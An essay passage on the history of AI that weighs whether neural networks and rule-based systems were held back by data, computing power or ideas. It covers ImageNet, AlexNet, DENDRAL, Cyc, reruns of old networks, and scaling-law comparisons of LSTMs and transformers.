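The missing data came from Fei-Fei Li, a computer vision researcher who was hardly thinking about neural networks. As a doctoral student, she had built a collection of 9,000 labelled images and found that programs did better with larger and more varied collections. In 2007, at Princeton, she set out to build one that covered every common kind of object. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that she took her categories from WordNet, a database of English words, and collected candidate pictures through image search. People then had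 to check the pictures, which Li and her student Jia Deng calculated would take Princeton undergraduates more than 18 years.

Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone can do small tasks for pay, cut that to two. Three people looked at each picture. The finished collection, ImageNet, had 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories.

The computing power came from graphics processors, which were made for video games. A graphics processor contains hundreds of small units that draw different parts of a scene at once, and in 2006 the chipmaker Nvidia released software that let programmers use them for other work. Backpropagation suits these chips because it divides easily into small pieces that can run at the same time. In a 2008 experiment that Dean cites, a graphics processor ran some learning programs up to 72.6 times as fast as the best versions for an ordinary processor. This helps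 explain Dean's factor of a million. If ordinary chips doubled in speed every eighteen months, they would have become only about 4,000 times as fast between 1990 and 2008. Multiplying that by 72.6 gives roughly 300,000.

Hinton's laboratory tried graphics processors on speech first, with a small data set and pre-training. The network identified speech sounds with an error rate of 23.0%, compared with a previous best of 24.4%, a small improvement on thirty years of work by others.

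With ImageNet, the data grew as well. Li ran a yearly contest on a subset of 1,000 categories, in which a program counted as right if the correct label was among its five best guesses. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011 and hardly improved on earlier work. In 2012 Hinton's students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered AlexNet, a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million images with two graphics cards. Its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.1% for the next best entry, from the University of Tokyo.

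AlexNet is the best single piece of evidence that early neural networks were limited by a lack of data and computing power, because its design was old. Yann LeCun had described a network of the same kind in 1998, with seven layers and 60,000 adjustable weights. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million weights, and Understanding AI finds few other differences in architecture.

AlexNet did add a few fixes to the old design, though. It used rectified linear units, which Hinton says train much faster. It also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in a layer for each training example, so that the network cannot rely on any one of them and is less likely to memorise its examples. Memorising was a serious danger because the network had 50 weights for every labelled image. The contest therefore shows that an old design could win with these fixes and far more data and computing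 power, but not how the same network would have done without the fixes. Later reruns of old networks address that question more directly.

The support vector machines in the two earlier contests were trained on the same images but gained little from them. A large data set helps only a method that can use it, so the resource explanation was never that resources alone were enough.

### AlexNet on older computers

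How long would the same training have taken on the machines of the 1990s? To label one image, AlexNet performs roughly 1.4 billion arithmetic operations, and working backwards to adjust the weights takes about twice as many again. That makes 4.2 billion operations per image. Training went through the 1.2 million images about 90 times, so the total comes to

4.2 × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

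Dividing by a machine's speed gives the time, if the program can use all of that speed.

| Machine | FLOP per second | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Workstation, 1990 | 10⁷ | about 1,600 years |
| Connection Machine with 64,000 processors, about 1990 | 3 × 10⁹ | about 5 years |
| Supercomputer, 1997 | 10¹² | about 6 days |

Programmers actually achieved the speed in the middle row with backpropagation. Unlike Moravec's robot-mapping program, backpropagation could run on a Connection Machine with almost no time lost to communication between processors. Neural networks were therefore unusually well suited to parallel machines, long before graphics cards made such machines cheap.

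The table also shows that the shortfall in computing power varied greatly between computers. A 1990 workstation was far too slow: to finish in six days, it would have had to be 100,000 times as fast, though this is less than the "millions" on Hinton's slide. The big Connection Machine would have had to be about 300 times as fast. A fast enough computer existed by 1997, but nobody used one to train such a network for the next fifteen years.

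Part of the reason is that researchers need many training runs to find settings that work, and few could have booked a leading supercomputer for months. Hinton makes this point in his lecture when he credits "convenient" computing power and adds that the inconvenient kind isn't much use.

The larger reason was the lack of training data. The 1.2 million labelled images did not exist in 1990 or 1997, and neither did the image search and online workforce that Li used to assemble them. So for the last fifteen years of the wait, data was at least as scarce as speed. Hinton also considers data important in explaining the defeat of neural networks in the 1990s. In a slide in *Artificial Intelligence and the Vector Institute*, he concedes that other learning methods worked better on the modest data sets of the time.

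### Why rules did not get cheaper

Defenders of this view have to show that more data and computing power could not also have overcome the limits of rule-based systems. Their best argument concerns the human effort those systems required.

The argument starts from the observation that the natural world has an apparently endless supply of rare complications. A program that handles the common cases meets less common ones, and then rarer ones still. McDermott ran into this with R1's special cases. Each further improvement therefore takes more effort than the last. If, for example, a program's error fell in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the effort put into it, halving the error would take 16 times the effort.

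That effort can come from people, who write rules, or from computers, which adjust weights. If the price of computing halves every eighteen months, the owner of a learning program can wait six years and buy 16 times as much computing for the same money. To increase effort as much, the owner of a rule-based program has to hire 16 times as many people, at wages that don't fall.

The rule-based system R1 grew by about 100 rules a month in 1979. At that pace, one team would need more than 800 years to write a million rules. In 1990 this looked no worse than training AlexNet, which would have taken a workstation 1,600 years. By 2012 two graphics cards could train AlexNet in a practical amount of time, but writing the rules would still have taken one team more than 800 years. More teams could have finished sooner, but the total wages would have been the same.

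This argument allows, as Moravec's did, that hand-written programs made sense while computing was expensive. The mistake was to expect the approach to last.

Labelling data also takes human effort, as Brooks objected to Sutton. ImageNet took about 42 million judgements. But labelling pictures needs no specialist, so Li could give the work to thousands of strangers, which McDermott could not have done with R1's rules. This difference was not obvious in advance. MIT Lincoln Laboratory warned in its study that too little was known about how training time would grow, and that if large networks needed human supervision throughout, they might take as much effort as conventional programming.

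### Hinton's stronger claim

Hinton goes further and argues that hand-written rules were wrong in principle. In his view, a thought is a large pattern of numerical activity, which a word or symbol refers to but does not contain. A program that reasons by applying rules to symbols is therefore "missing all the content", and he calls the attempt hopeless. On this view, adding more rules would not help, because it would only add more symbols without the content.

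Hinton's main evidence is machine translation. He describes it as a perfect problem for symbolic AI, since both input and output are strings of symbols and linguists already know many of the rules. In 2014, groups at Google and in Montreal translated text with neural networks that started from random weights. One network turned a sentence into a long list of numbers, and another turned the list into a sentence in the second language. Within a few years this method worked very well, and Hinton calls it the final nail in the coffin of symbolic AI.

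Translation shows that a program can do without hand-written grammar in a field where grammar seemed indispensable, but it is weaker evidence that the lists of numbers made the difference. Hand-written rules for language had lost ground to statistical programs without neural networks long before 2014. Dean told Patel about a 2007 Google translation system that relied on counts of five-word sequences in two trillion words of text. Those counts are about as close to bare symbols as a program can get, and the translation team had won a DARPA contest by a wide margin. The 2007 system and the later neural ones both relied on an enormous amount of text, but they did not share a way of representing meaning.

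### Why excuse one failure and not the other?

In 1990 both camps could respond to failure by asking for more, whether rules for an expert system or processors for a neural network. A sceptic who had seen Dean's processors fall short, and then Hillis's 64,000, had reasonable grounds to think the idea behind neural networks was at fault. Hinton recalls that reviewers at leading conferences rejected neural network papers on those grounds, in one case because a vision program that learned everything could teach them nothing about vision. Asking for more turned out to be justified for networks, but only the result of 2012 established that.

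No comparable result settles the question for rule-based systems. AlexNet's leading rivals were other vision programs, not expert systems. Hinton's slides describe the vision programs of 2012 as complicated multi-stage systems with much hand-engineering, in which a learning procedure typically tuned a few numbers in the early stages. AlexNet's victory counts against designing visual features by hand, but it doesn't indicate how an expert system would perform with a thousand times as many rules.

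The argument from prices fills part of this gap, but it is also a resource explanation. According to this argument, rule-based systems ran short of human labour, the one input that never became cheap, and might have kept improving if someone had paid for enough of it. This depends on the assumption that knowledge can enter a symbolic system only by hand. But if Hinton's argument from meaning is right, a program of bare symbols should go on failing however many rules it has. The two arguments therefore predict different results for a project that keeps adding hand-written knowledge for decades while its computers get faster.

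## The view that rule-based systems lacked knowledge or ideas, and not computing power

The best-known defenders of symbolic AI attributed its limits to a lack of knowledge or ideas, not to slow computers. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who directed the DENDRAL project, thought programs contained too little knowledge. On that view, symbolic AI lacked a resource, as neural networks did, and more of it should have helped. McCarthy thought researchers had yet to find a way to express common knowledge so that a program could reason with it. If so, the field lacked ideas, and its programs could have made little use of extra knowledge or speed.

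### What DENDRAL gained from more chemistry

DENDRAL inferred the structure of an organic molecule from its chemical formula and its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments the molecule breaks into when an instrument bombards it. The program generated possible arrangements of the atoms, predicted the spectrum of each, and compared the predictions with the measurement. The number of arrangements grows rapidly with the size of the molecule, so the program needed reasons to discard most of them. One rule excluded any structure with two joined oxygen atoms, because such compounds are unstable.

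In an interview published by the Computer History Museum (2013), Feigenbaum describes how his group got such rules from Carl Djerassi, a leading specialist in mass spectrometry. They deliberately showed Djerassi poor results. When he called them stupid, they asked what he knew about mass spectrometry that they didn't. From 1966 to early 1968 they added more and more of his answers to the program while barely changing its search method, and its short lists of candidates kept getting better. Feigenbaum's slogan for this was "in the knowledge lies the power".

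Douglas Lenat later joined Feigenbaum in turning the slogan into a general theory. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) shows how many candidate structures DENDRAL had left for one compound, C₂₀H₄₃N, after it received each kind of knowledge.

| Knowledge added | Candidates left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Number of bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
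| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| Basic chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 1 |

They remark that someone with 43 million processors could perhaps have searched the full list blindly by 1995, but could already have asked a chemist in 1965.

Almost all of the reduction comes in the last row. Across the rows above it, the list shrinks by a factor of only 40. Feigenbaum (1977) explains in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* that, for the last row, the group added measurements from a second instrument and a simple theory for interpreting them. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the new knowledge and how much from the new measurements.

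PUFF, a lung-diagnosis program, provides clearer evidence. Feigenbaum's group took MYCIN, removed its rules about infections, and added 55 rules from a specialist in lung function. This took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with expert diagnoses about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match the group required. Since MYCIN's inference engine contained no medical knowledge, PUFF's competence came from the new rules. Feigenbaum concluded that programs must be "knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor". But PUFF shows only that 55 rules were enough for one narrow task, and doesn't show what a million rules would do.

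### The knowledge principle

Lenat and Feigenbaum's knowledge principle holds that a program does a complex task well mainly because of the specific knowledge it can apply. They argued that faster hardware is a poor substitute because it speeds up a search by a constant factor, whereas knowledge can make the search grow more slowly.

Suppose a search has three choices at each step, and knowledge rules out one of them. Over twenty steps, the number of possible sequences falls from 3.5 billion to about 1 million, a factor of roughly 3,300. Over forty steps, it falls by a factor of about 11 million. A computer 3,300 times as fast could make up for the missing knowledge on the shorter problem, but it would still be far too slow to do so on the longer one.

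Lenat and Feigenbaum allowed that a large enough increase in speed could solve tasks with a fixed standard of success without their principle, such as beating every human chess player or recognising speech as fast as people talk. Faster search achieved this in chess in 1997.

They also expected the benefit of adding rules to level off within any one field. By their estimate, 50 to 1,000 rules bring a program to the level of an ordinary practitioner, and a similar number more take it most of the way to full expertise. R1, with its 750 rules about computer configuration, roughly fits this pattern, and having a hundred times as many would not have made it proportionally more useful.

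### The breadth hypothesis

On this view, expert systems lacked knowledge from outside their field. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin disease program that is given a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. Their breadth hypothesis holds that a program in an unexpected situation often has to fall back on increasingly general knowledge or draw an analogy with something specific from a distant field.

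One of their examples concerns a factory where someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would realise that the machine can still mill large parts but small ones might fall through. A typical expert system for scheduling the factory's work has only one level of detail built in, so it can't adapt. Language raises the same problem. In "The box is in the pen", the pen is an enclosure, while in "The ink is in the pen" it is something to write with. To tell which is meant, a reader needs to know the usual sizes of boxes and pens, which the grammar doesn't supply.

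Lenat and Feigenbaum admitted that they had less evidence for the breadth hypothesis than for the knowledge principle. Expert systems did fail on problems their rules didn't cover, but nobody had yet built a program with broad general knowledge to see whether it would fail less.

### A million pieces of common knowledge

Lenat had started such a project, called Cyc, in 1984. His team went through encyclopedia articles sentence by sentence and entered what each article's writer assumed readers already knew. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a knowledge base of under a million frames, each holding information about one concept, would significantly improve performance. They expected building it to take two person-centuries of work, $50 million and about a decade.

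They cited three estimates of the number of frames. Lenat's team multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each, which gives 900,000. A Japanese dictionary project allowed one frame for each of 200,000 words in a few languages. Minsky assumed that a person stores four lasting memories an hour for the 200,000 hours from birth to adulthood, which gives about 800,000.

This agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. In *Douglas Lenat*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Lenat recalled a 1984 meeting where everyone arrived at an estimate of about a million by different routes. One person assumed that people store perhaps one thing every 30 seconds until about age ten. At sixteen waking hours a day, that actually comes to about 7 million, and the assumed rate is thirty times the rate in Minsky's published estimate. By the time of the interview, Lenat put the number needed at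 tens of millions and the work at a couple of person-millennia.

The budget was also optimistic about labour. Writing a million frames in 200 person-years would have required about 400 frames per person per month, four times the rate at which R1 had gained rules in 1979.

Lenat and Feigenbaum meant typing in knowledge to be only the first stage. They expected people to enter it at a fairly constant rate, while a program that could read would learn faster the more it already contained, so reading would eventually overtake typing. They allowed about a decade for typing and another for reading. After reaching the limits of human knowledge, the program would have to make its own discoveries.

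They rejected starting with learning because Lenat had tried it. His program Eurisko used rules of thumb to make discoveries, including new rules of thumb. It ran for several thousand hours of processor time in half a dozen fields. Lenat expected processor time to be the limit, but found that Eurisko stalled because it had started with too little common knowledge.

### Knowledge as data under another name

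This view is a form of the data explanation. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued, as Hinton did, that the method was adequate but programs had far too little to work with. They proposed that intelligent behaviour needs no sophisticated reasoning method beyond those already known. On a graph of how fast a program learns against how much it knows, they placed every existing program at the far left, where the curve is nearly flat. The graph was a sketch that wasn't based on measurements, so it predicted that more knowledge would help but didn't provide a scaling law that could be used for planning.

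They did not see the resemblance to neural networks. They listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among what they considered vain hopes for a simple route to intelligence.

Goel argues in *Looking back, looking ahead* that the names of the symbolic and neural schools obscure their real disagreement. The symbolic school is committed to using knowledge with only modest amounts of input data, while the neural school is committed to learning from large amounts of data with little or no prior knowledge. The two data explanations therefore differ over whether a program must already contain knowledge before it can learn much from text.

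Large language models have since provided part of the answer, because they acquire a great deal of common knowledge from text without hand-entered facts. Wolfram, in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, suspects that they could now generate many of the statements people typed into Cyc. He takes their success as strong evidence that common sense doesn't require structured logic, though he says they may be much less efficient and perhaps less reliable than a symbolic program. He never managed to use Cyc himself, so he is not comparing measured results.

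Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that programs needed far more general knowledge and that reading would become the faster way to supply it. They were wrong, at least for neural networks, that people had to type in the first million pieces of knowledge. This leaves open whether a symbolic system could have started learning by reading without that work.

### McCarthy's question about MYCIN

McCarthy read a draft of the 1987 paper and doubted that more knowledge would be enough. In a letter about the draft, McCarthy (1987) objected that researchers had always accepted that a program needs knowledge of its subject. MYCIN had no representation of events occurring in time, so it couldn't plan a treatment, and it had no information that bacteria are organisms. McCarthy asked whether someone could add these things as rules or would have to rewrite the whole program. He guessed that MYCIN needed a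 new foundation, but that its existing rules could be kept mostly unchanged.

McCarthy also described a program with one frame about horses and another about children's birthday parties, but nothing connecting them. If someone proposes bringing a horse to a party to give rides, the program has to work out whether the horse suits the children's ages, whether they should all watch while each takes a turn, and what to do about any who are frightened. This requires combining facts from both frames and from others. McCarthy thought this clearly required logic or something equivalent, and the draft did not explain how Cyc would do it.

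The letter raises a difficulty in testing whether symbolic systems lacked knowledge. If new rules don't fit the old representation, researchers have to change the method as well as the knowledge, as they did with neural networks when they corrected the starting weights.

In their published paper, Lenat and Feigenbaum accept that time, space and belief are hard to represent, and report that the Cyc team was putting a large effort into them. They expected to find suitable representations by entering knowledge and fixing whatever proved awkward, whereas McCarthy expected the understanding to come first.

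### Were the computers of 1977 fast enough?

McCarthy (2007) says in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* that the computers of thirty years earlier, which ran at about 1 MIPS, were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". He did accept that AI needed some minimum of computing power. McCarthy (1989) remarks that Turing died in 1954, before computers were good enough to do much AI.

McCarthy reasoned that when a computer needs a lot of computation to match a person, its programmers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. Chess programs, for instance, consider the whole position at once, while people divide it into parts and analyse how the parts interact. According to McCarthy, the winning program of 1997 made up for this with many millions of times as much computation. He compared the field's interest in winning at chess to geneticists organising fruit fly races.

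If McCarthy was right, no one could predict from hardware trends when AI would succeed, and a program with human abilities should be possible on a 1977 computer.

That last consequence is hard to test. AlexNet needed far more computing power than a 1990 workstation had, but McCarthy could call this another case of computation replacing understanding. By the same reasoning, every success that uses a lot of computation becomes evidence of a missing idea. Only an efficient program, or a proof that none exists, would settle the question. Moravec's estimates of the brain's speed make such a program look unlikely. McCarthy could be right only if those estimates were badly wrong or most of what the brain computes were unnecessary.

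Go tested McCarthy's view more directly. He wrote in 2007 that Go programs were very bad despite considerable effort, and he blamed their inability to divide a position into parts. The programs that later succeeded depended on a new idea, the learned value function, but they also used a great deal of computation. Go therefore supports the claim that more speed was not enough, but not the claim that old computers would have been fast enough.

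Minsky also thought the main shortage was of ideas. In NOVA's *Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, recorded in 2010, he said that building an intelligent machine was probably not so hard, and that it would need twenty or thirty ways of solving different kinds of problem and a higher-level part to choose among them. He thought researchers were wasting their time by each looking for a single method, such as statistics, simulated evolution or formal logic, that would solve everything. This criticism applies to programs built only on logic as well as to neural networks.

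Lenat's view of hardware was less extreme than McCarthy's. Garfinkel (1997), in *2001 Double Take*, asked specialists how close they were to building HAL, the talking computer in the film *2001*. David Stork of Stanford thought a few hundred supercomputers could supply the necessary power. Lenat said the difference between HAL and an ordinary PC was the common knowledge people share. Both statements could be true even if a 1977 machine was too slow.

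### Where ideas come from

The obvious reply to McCarthy is that researchers find ideas by running programs, which requires computing power. Feigenbaum's account supports this. He told the Computer History Museum that he was better at discovering than inventing, and that McCarthy did not experiment much with his ideas. Lenat and Feigenbaum made experimentation a principle of research, arguing that because intelligence is so poorly understood, the best way to study it is to build programs that can surprise their makers.

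Shared computers did slow such experiments. DENDRAL first ran on the machine at McCarthy's laboratory, where it competed for time with robotics experiments, a new programming language and a composer who was inventing a form of computer music. The machine was badly overloaded, and the chemists had to drive twenty minutes each way to use it. The group eventually moved to another computer on campus and needed extra money to pay for time on it.

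Minsky also said in Edge's *Smart Machines* that theories of the mind such as Freud's and Piaget's had been too complex to test in controlled experiments on people, but that computers were now powerful enough to simulate theories of that kind. On this account, researchers still need ideas and can use faster machines to find out which ones are wrong.

There is little evidence that slow computers kept symbolic researchers from finding better ideas. DENDRAL's builders got more computer time when they asked for it, and they learned to add more knowledge of chemistry to the program. Eurisko had thousands of hours of computer time and still ran short of knowledge. More computing power would have allowed more attempts, but these experiments do not suggest that it would have changed their main result.

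### The argument from unequal investment

Another defence of symbolic AI is that it has never received resources like those spent on neural networks, or that researchers gave up on it too early. In the NOVA interview, Minsky said that the researchers of 1956 had expected machines about as smart as people within thirty or forty years, and that he still thought this could have happened. But the great laboratories disappeared, companies no longer started projects that would take ten years to pay off, and after the 1970s almost none of his students became professors. He wanted funders to support more people for five or ten years at a time so that they could develop more complicated theories.

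In the 1980s, however, symbolic AI had more money than neural networks. By 1985, companies were investing twenty times as much in expert systems as the $50 million a year that DARPA's panels later recommended for neural networks. Japan's government also put immense resources into its Fifth Generation project, which, as Wolfram notes, emphasised many of the same rule-based techniques as Lenat.

Defenders can answer that this money did not test the breadth hypothesis. Most of it went into separate products, each for a narrow task. Lenat and Feigenbaum explain that a company couldn't simply connect these products, because each system's builders had simplified time, space and belief to suit their own problem. A thousand systems with 500 rules each therefore couldn't simply be combined into one knowledge base of half a million rules.

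Sceptics reply that funding follows results. Neural networks began to win contests and investors paid for larger ones, while expert systems disappointed their customers and lost support. But results also depend on funding. Neural networks needed ImageNet and cheap graphics processors to show their worth, so a funder who looked only at results in the late 1990s would have given up on them. Poor results from a small project are therefore weak evidence of how a large one would perform.

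This answer shows that symbolic AI might have deserved more money, but not that the investment would have paid off. Researchers could also test neural networks in stages. Hinton's laboratory improved speech recognition with a small data set before it trained a much larger network on ImageNet. Lenat's plan offered less early evidence, because it called for about a decade of typing in knowledge before the program could learn faster by reading. Lenat and Feigenbaum compared the missing knowledge to a mattress in the road. Each driver finds it quicker to go around the mattress than to stop and move it. That explains why investors might neglect a good project, but not how they could tell early on that it is good.

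Equal spending also doesn't provide the same kind of test, because most of the money for a hand-built knowledge base goes on wages. The 1987 budget allowed $250,000 per person-year. At that rate, the 2,000 person-years that Lenat later reported would cost about $500 million, half of what companies invested in expert systems in 1985 alone. Cyc was small compared with the expert-systems industry, but it received ten times the labour its founders had asked for, so its record can provide more evidence about hand-entered knowledge than the failure of narrow expert systems can.

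In 2023, Lenat and the psychologist Gary Marcus made a more limited case in a paper on what language models could learn from Cyc. A program that reasons from explicit statements can show every step of an argument and the source of each statement. They argued that trustworthy AI would need this ability as well as those of language models, and no longer called for choosing hand-entered knowledge over neural networks.

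## Do old neural networks work when given modern data and computers?

The claim that only a lack of data and computing power held AI back is easier to test for neural networks than for symbolic AI. Researchers can retrain an old design with modern data and computers and count its mistakes. AlexNet came close to such a test, but Hinton's group changed the design as well as the scale.

### A plain network on a graphics card

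By 2010, the best programs for reading handwritten digits used convolution, pre-training or elaborate support vector machines. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), including Schmidhuber, asked whether any of this was necessary, or whether the plain network of the 1980s, in which every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, only had to be bigger and train for longer.

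They tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They used ordinary backpropagation without pre-training and adjusted the weights after every image. Before each pass, they slightly deformed all the training images by rotating, stretching and slanting them and by adding distortions that imitate an unsteady hand, so the network was almost never trained on the same image twice. A graphics card ran the training about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor.

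| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 23.4 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.26 | 44.2 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.69 | 66.7 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.11 | 114.5 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.86 | 107.7 | 0.44% |

The best of these networks misread 35 of the 10,000 test images. The previous record was 39, set by a convolutional network with pre-training. A difference of four images could be luck, but the plain network had at least matched much more complicated methods. It also made half as many mistakes as an earlier plain network with a single hidden layer of 800 units.

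The training that took 114.5 hours would have taken about 190 days on an ordinary processor of 2010. Processors were at least 20 times slower still in the late 1990s, when researchers first tried plain networks on MNIST, so the same run would have taken more than ten years then. The networks in the first four rows of the table all had the same unlimited supply of deformed images, so comparing them isolates the effect of size, and nine times as many weights cut the error by more than a quarter.

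The two faults of method that Hinton identified did need correcting, but the corrections were small and were available in the 1990s. Cireşan and colleagues picked starting weights at random between −0.05 and 0.05. They calculated each unit's output with an S-shaped formula that LeCun had used by 1998, *y* = 1.7159 tanh(0.6666*x*). In their nine-layer network, each hidden layer has 1,000 units. When the error signal passes back through one of these layers, each unit adds up 1,000 contributions with random signs. Weights in that range have a typical size of 0.029, so the sum is about √1000 × 0.029 ≈ 0.91 times as strong as the incoming signal. The slope of the formula, which is at most 1.14, can raise this to 1.04, so at the start of training the signal can cross all nine layers at nearly full strength. With the 1986 formula and the same weights, it would have lost more than three quarters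 of its strength at every layer.

The deformations are harder to classify. They added data without new labels, but people had to know which changes leave a digit recognisable. For instance, the group rotated and slanted 1s and 7s less than other digits because the two look alike. This small amount of human knowledge let the computer turn processing time into training data. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". They compared networks of different sizes but not different amounts of data, so their results can't show how much of the success came from the deformations.

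### LeCun's 1989 network on a laptop

A smaller experiment separates the contributions better. In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network that LeCun had trained in 1989 to read digits from postal codes. It had 9,760 weights and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. LeCun's workstation took three days to make 23 passes through the images, and Karpathy's laptop took 90 seconds, about 3,000 times as fast.

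The original images have disappeared, so Karpathy simulated them by shrinking digits from MNIST. He also had to guess some details of the design, such as the exact range of the starting weights. His copy made 82 mistakes on 2,007 test images, compared with LeCun's 102. He then changed the method step by step and separately tried adding data.

| Version | Training images | Test mistakes |
|---|---|---|
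| Rebuilt 1989 network | 7,291 | 82 |
| With a modern measure of error | 7,291 | 87 |
| Also with a modern procedure for adjusting weights | 7,291 | 72 |
| Also with images shifted by up to one pixel, and 60 passes | 7,291 | 43 |
| Also with dropout and rectified units, and 80 passes | 7,291 | 32 |
| 1989 method with more data, and 100 passes | 50,000 | 54 |
| All modern techniques with more data | 50,000 | 24 |

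Modern techniques removed 50 of the network's 82 mistakes, while seven times as much data removed 28. But 29 of those 50 disappeared when Karpathy began shifting the images, which simulates a larger data set. Cireşan and colleagues counted the same kind of technique as extra data. If shifting counts as data here too, the other techniques removed only about 21 mistakes, though the split would probably have changed if Karpathy had added the techniques in a different order.

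Karpathy used extra computing power to make more passes over the old data with the old method, but the results hardly improved. After 23 passes the network already misread only 45 of its 7,291 training images, so it had little left to learn from them. He expected a larger network to do better, but he did not train one, which would have needed a faster computer.

Switching to rectified units also didn't help much when he changed nothing else. The 1989 network had only four layers, too few for the error signal to fade badly.

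This result is a problem for the simplest form of the resource explanation, because researchers also lacked ideas. The version with 32 mistakes needed almost four times as much training as the original, or nearly twelve days on LeCun's workstation. LeCun could therefore have cut his errors by about 60% in 1989, with the same images and machine, if he had known the later techniques. But the improved network still only read digits, and Karpathy found nothing that would have let a 1989 workstation do what AlexNet did.

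### What a scaling law measures

Language models cover a much larger range of data and computing power than digit recognition, whose range is too small to show how a design behaves when its resources grow a millionfold. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 100 has a loss of 4.6, and a model that always gives it 1 in 10 has a loss of 2.3.

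As training compute *C* increases, the loss tends to follow

loss = floor + *a* · *C*^(−*b*)

where researchers fit *a*, *b* and the floor to the results of many training runs. The floor stands for the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The rest is the part that training can reduce.

The exponent *b* determines how quickly the reducible part shrinks as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−*b*). If *b* is 0.093, tenfold compute cuts it by 19%, and halving it takes about 1,700 times the compute. If *b* is 0.067, tenfold compute cuts it by only 14%, and halving it takes about 31,000 times the compute. An improvement that only lowers *a* has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor at any scale, while for one that raises *b*, the equivalent factor grows with the size of the training run.

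Developers also have to decide how to divide compute between a larger network and more text. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who published the best-known early scaling laws for language models in 2020, recommended using most of it for a larger network. With ten times the compute, they advised using 5.4 times as many weights and 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by about 3.2 times, a result known as Chinchilla after the model they trained. Later researchers traced the error in Kaplan's rule mainly to his team's use of small models, omission of some weights from the count, and use of a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

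Hoffmann's group fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of weights *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Adding weights shrinks the second term but not the third. With 100 million tokens, about the size of the legal text that IBM's speech group used in the 1980s, the third term is 2.4, and using more computing power to train a larger model cannot lower it. With a trillion tokens it is 0.18. A dataset of 100 million tokens lies far outside the range that Hoffmann's group tested, so 2.4 is only a rough guide. Still, the formula explains why Karpathy's extra passes achieved so little, since more computing power helps very little when data is the scarcer resource.

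### An LSTM against a transformer

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured *b* for the LSTM, a design from the 1990s, and the transformer, introduced in 2017. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries a memory forward, while a transformer compares the tokens in a passage directly with one another. They trained both models on the same collection of web pages, in passages of 128 tokens. For each design, they varied the width of the layers, tuned the size of the training steps, and fitted a curve to the best results.

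They also trained a "retro" transformer, which left out four later refinements.

| Design | Exponent *b* |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 |

The LSTM improves steadily with compute, as the resource explanation predicts, but more slowly than the transformer. Researchers usually express the difference as the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extending the curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives about 77 times.

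Most of the other changes since 2017 matter little. A newer way of keeping signals in a steady range between layers made training about 1.9 times as efficient, a newer way of marking each token's position 1.4 times, and a newer non-linearity 1.2 times. Changing the schedule for the size of the training steps made almost no difference. These gains also overlap, since multiplying the four separate estimates gives 3.55, but adding all four changes to the retro transformer made it only 1.33 times as efficient.

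Compute has grown so fast that a 77-fold handicap may have been surmountable. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grows by a factor of 4.1 each year. At that rate, 77-fold growth takes about three years. Researchers who had only LSTMs would have matched the transformer's 2017 results a few years later, if their machines could run LSTMs efficiently and someone kept paying for larger training runs.

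The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million weights and the largest LSTM 20.5 million, whereas current language models have billions. The LSTM also had only one layer. Two layers gave worse results at every size, but researchers have put far less effort into tuning LSTMs for large runs than into tuning transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. The LSTM also used a modern procedure for adjusting its weights, so it was not purely a 1990s design.

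Extrapolation adds more uncertainty than any of this. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 2023 computing budgets and estimated that better methods since the LSTM had produced a total gain of 3,360 times. Changing the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, while holding the results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gave estimates from 485 to 35,860 times, so we can be much more confident that better methods helped than about how much they helped.

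This comparison used the same training text throughout, so it can't measure what better data contributed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, varied the text by combining published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. They compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different collections are not comparable. With 10¹⁹ FLOP of training, better text helped as much as multiplying compute by 12, and better recipes helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7. The newer collections came from broader searches of the web and better filtering, so counting tokens alone misses part of what early neural networks lacked.

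### Would a better design have helped in 1990?

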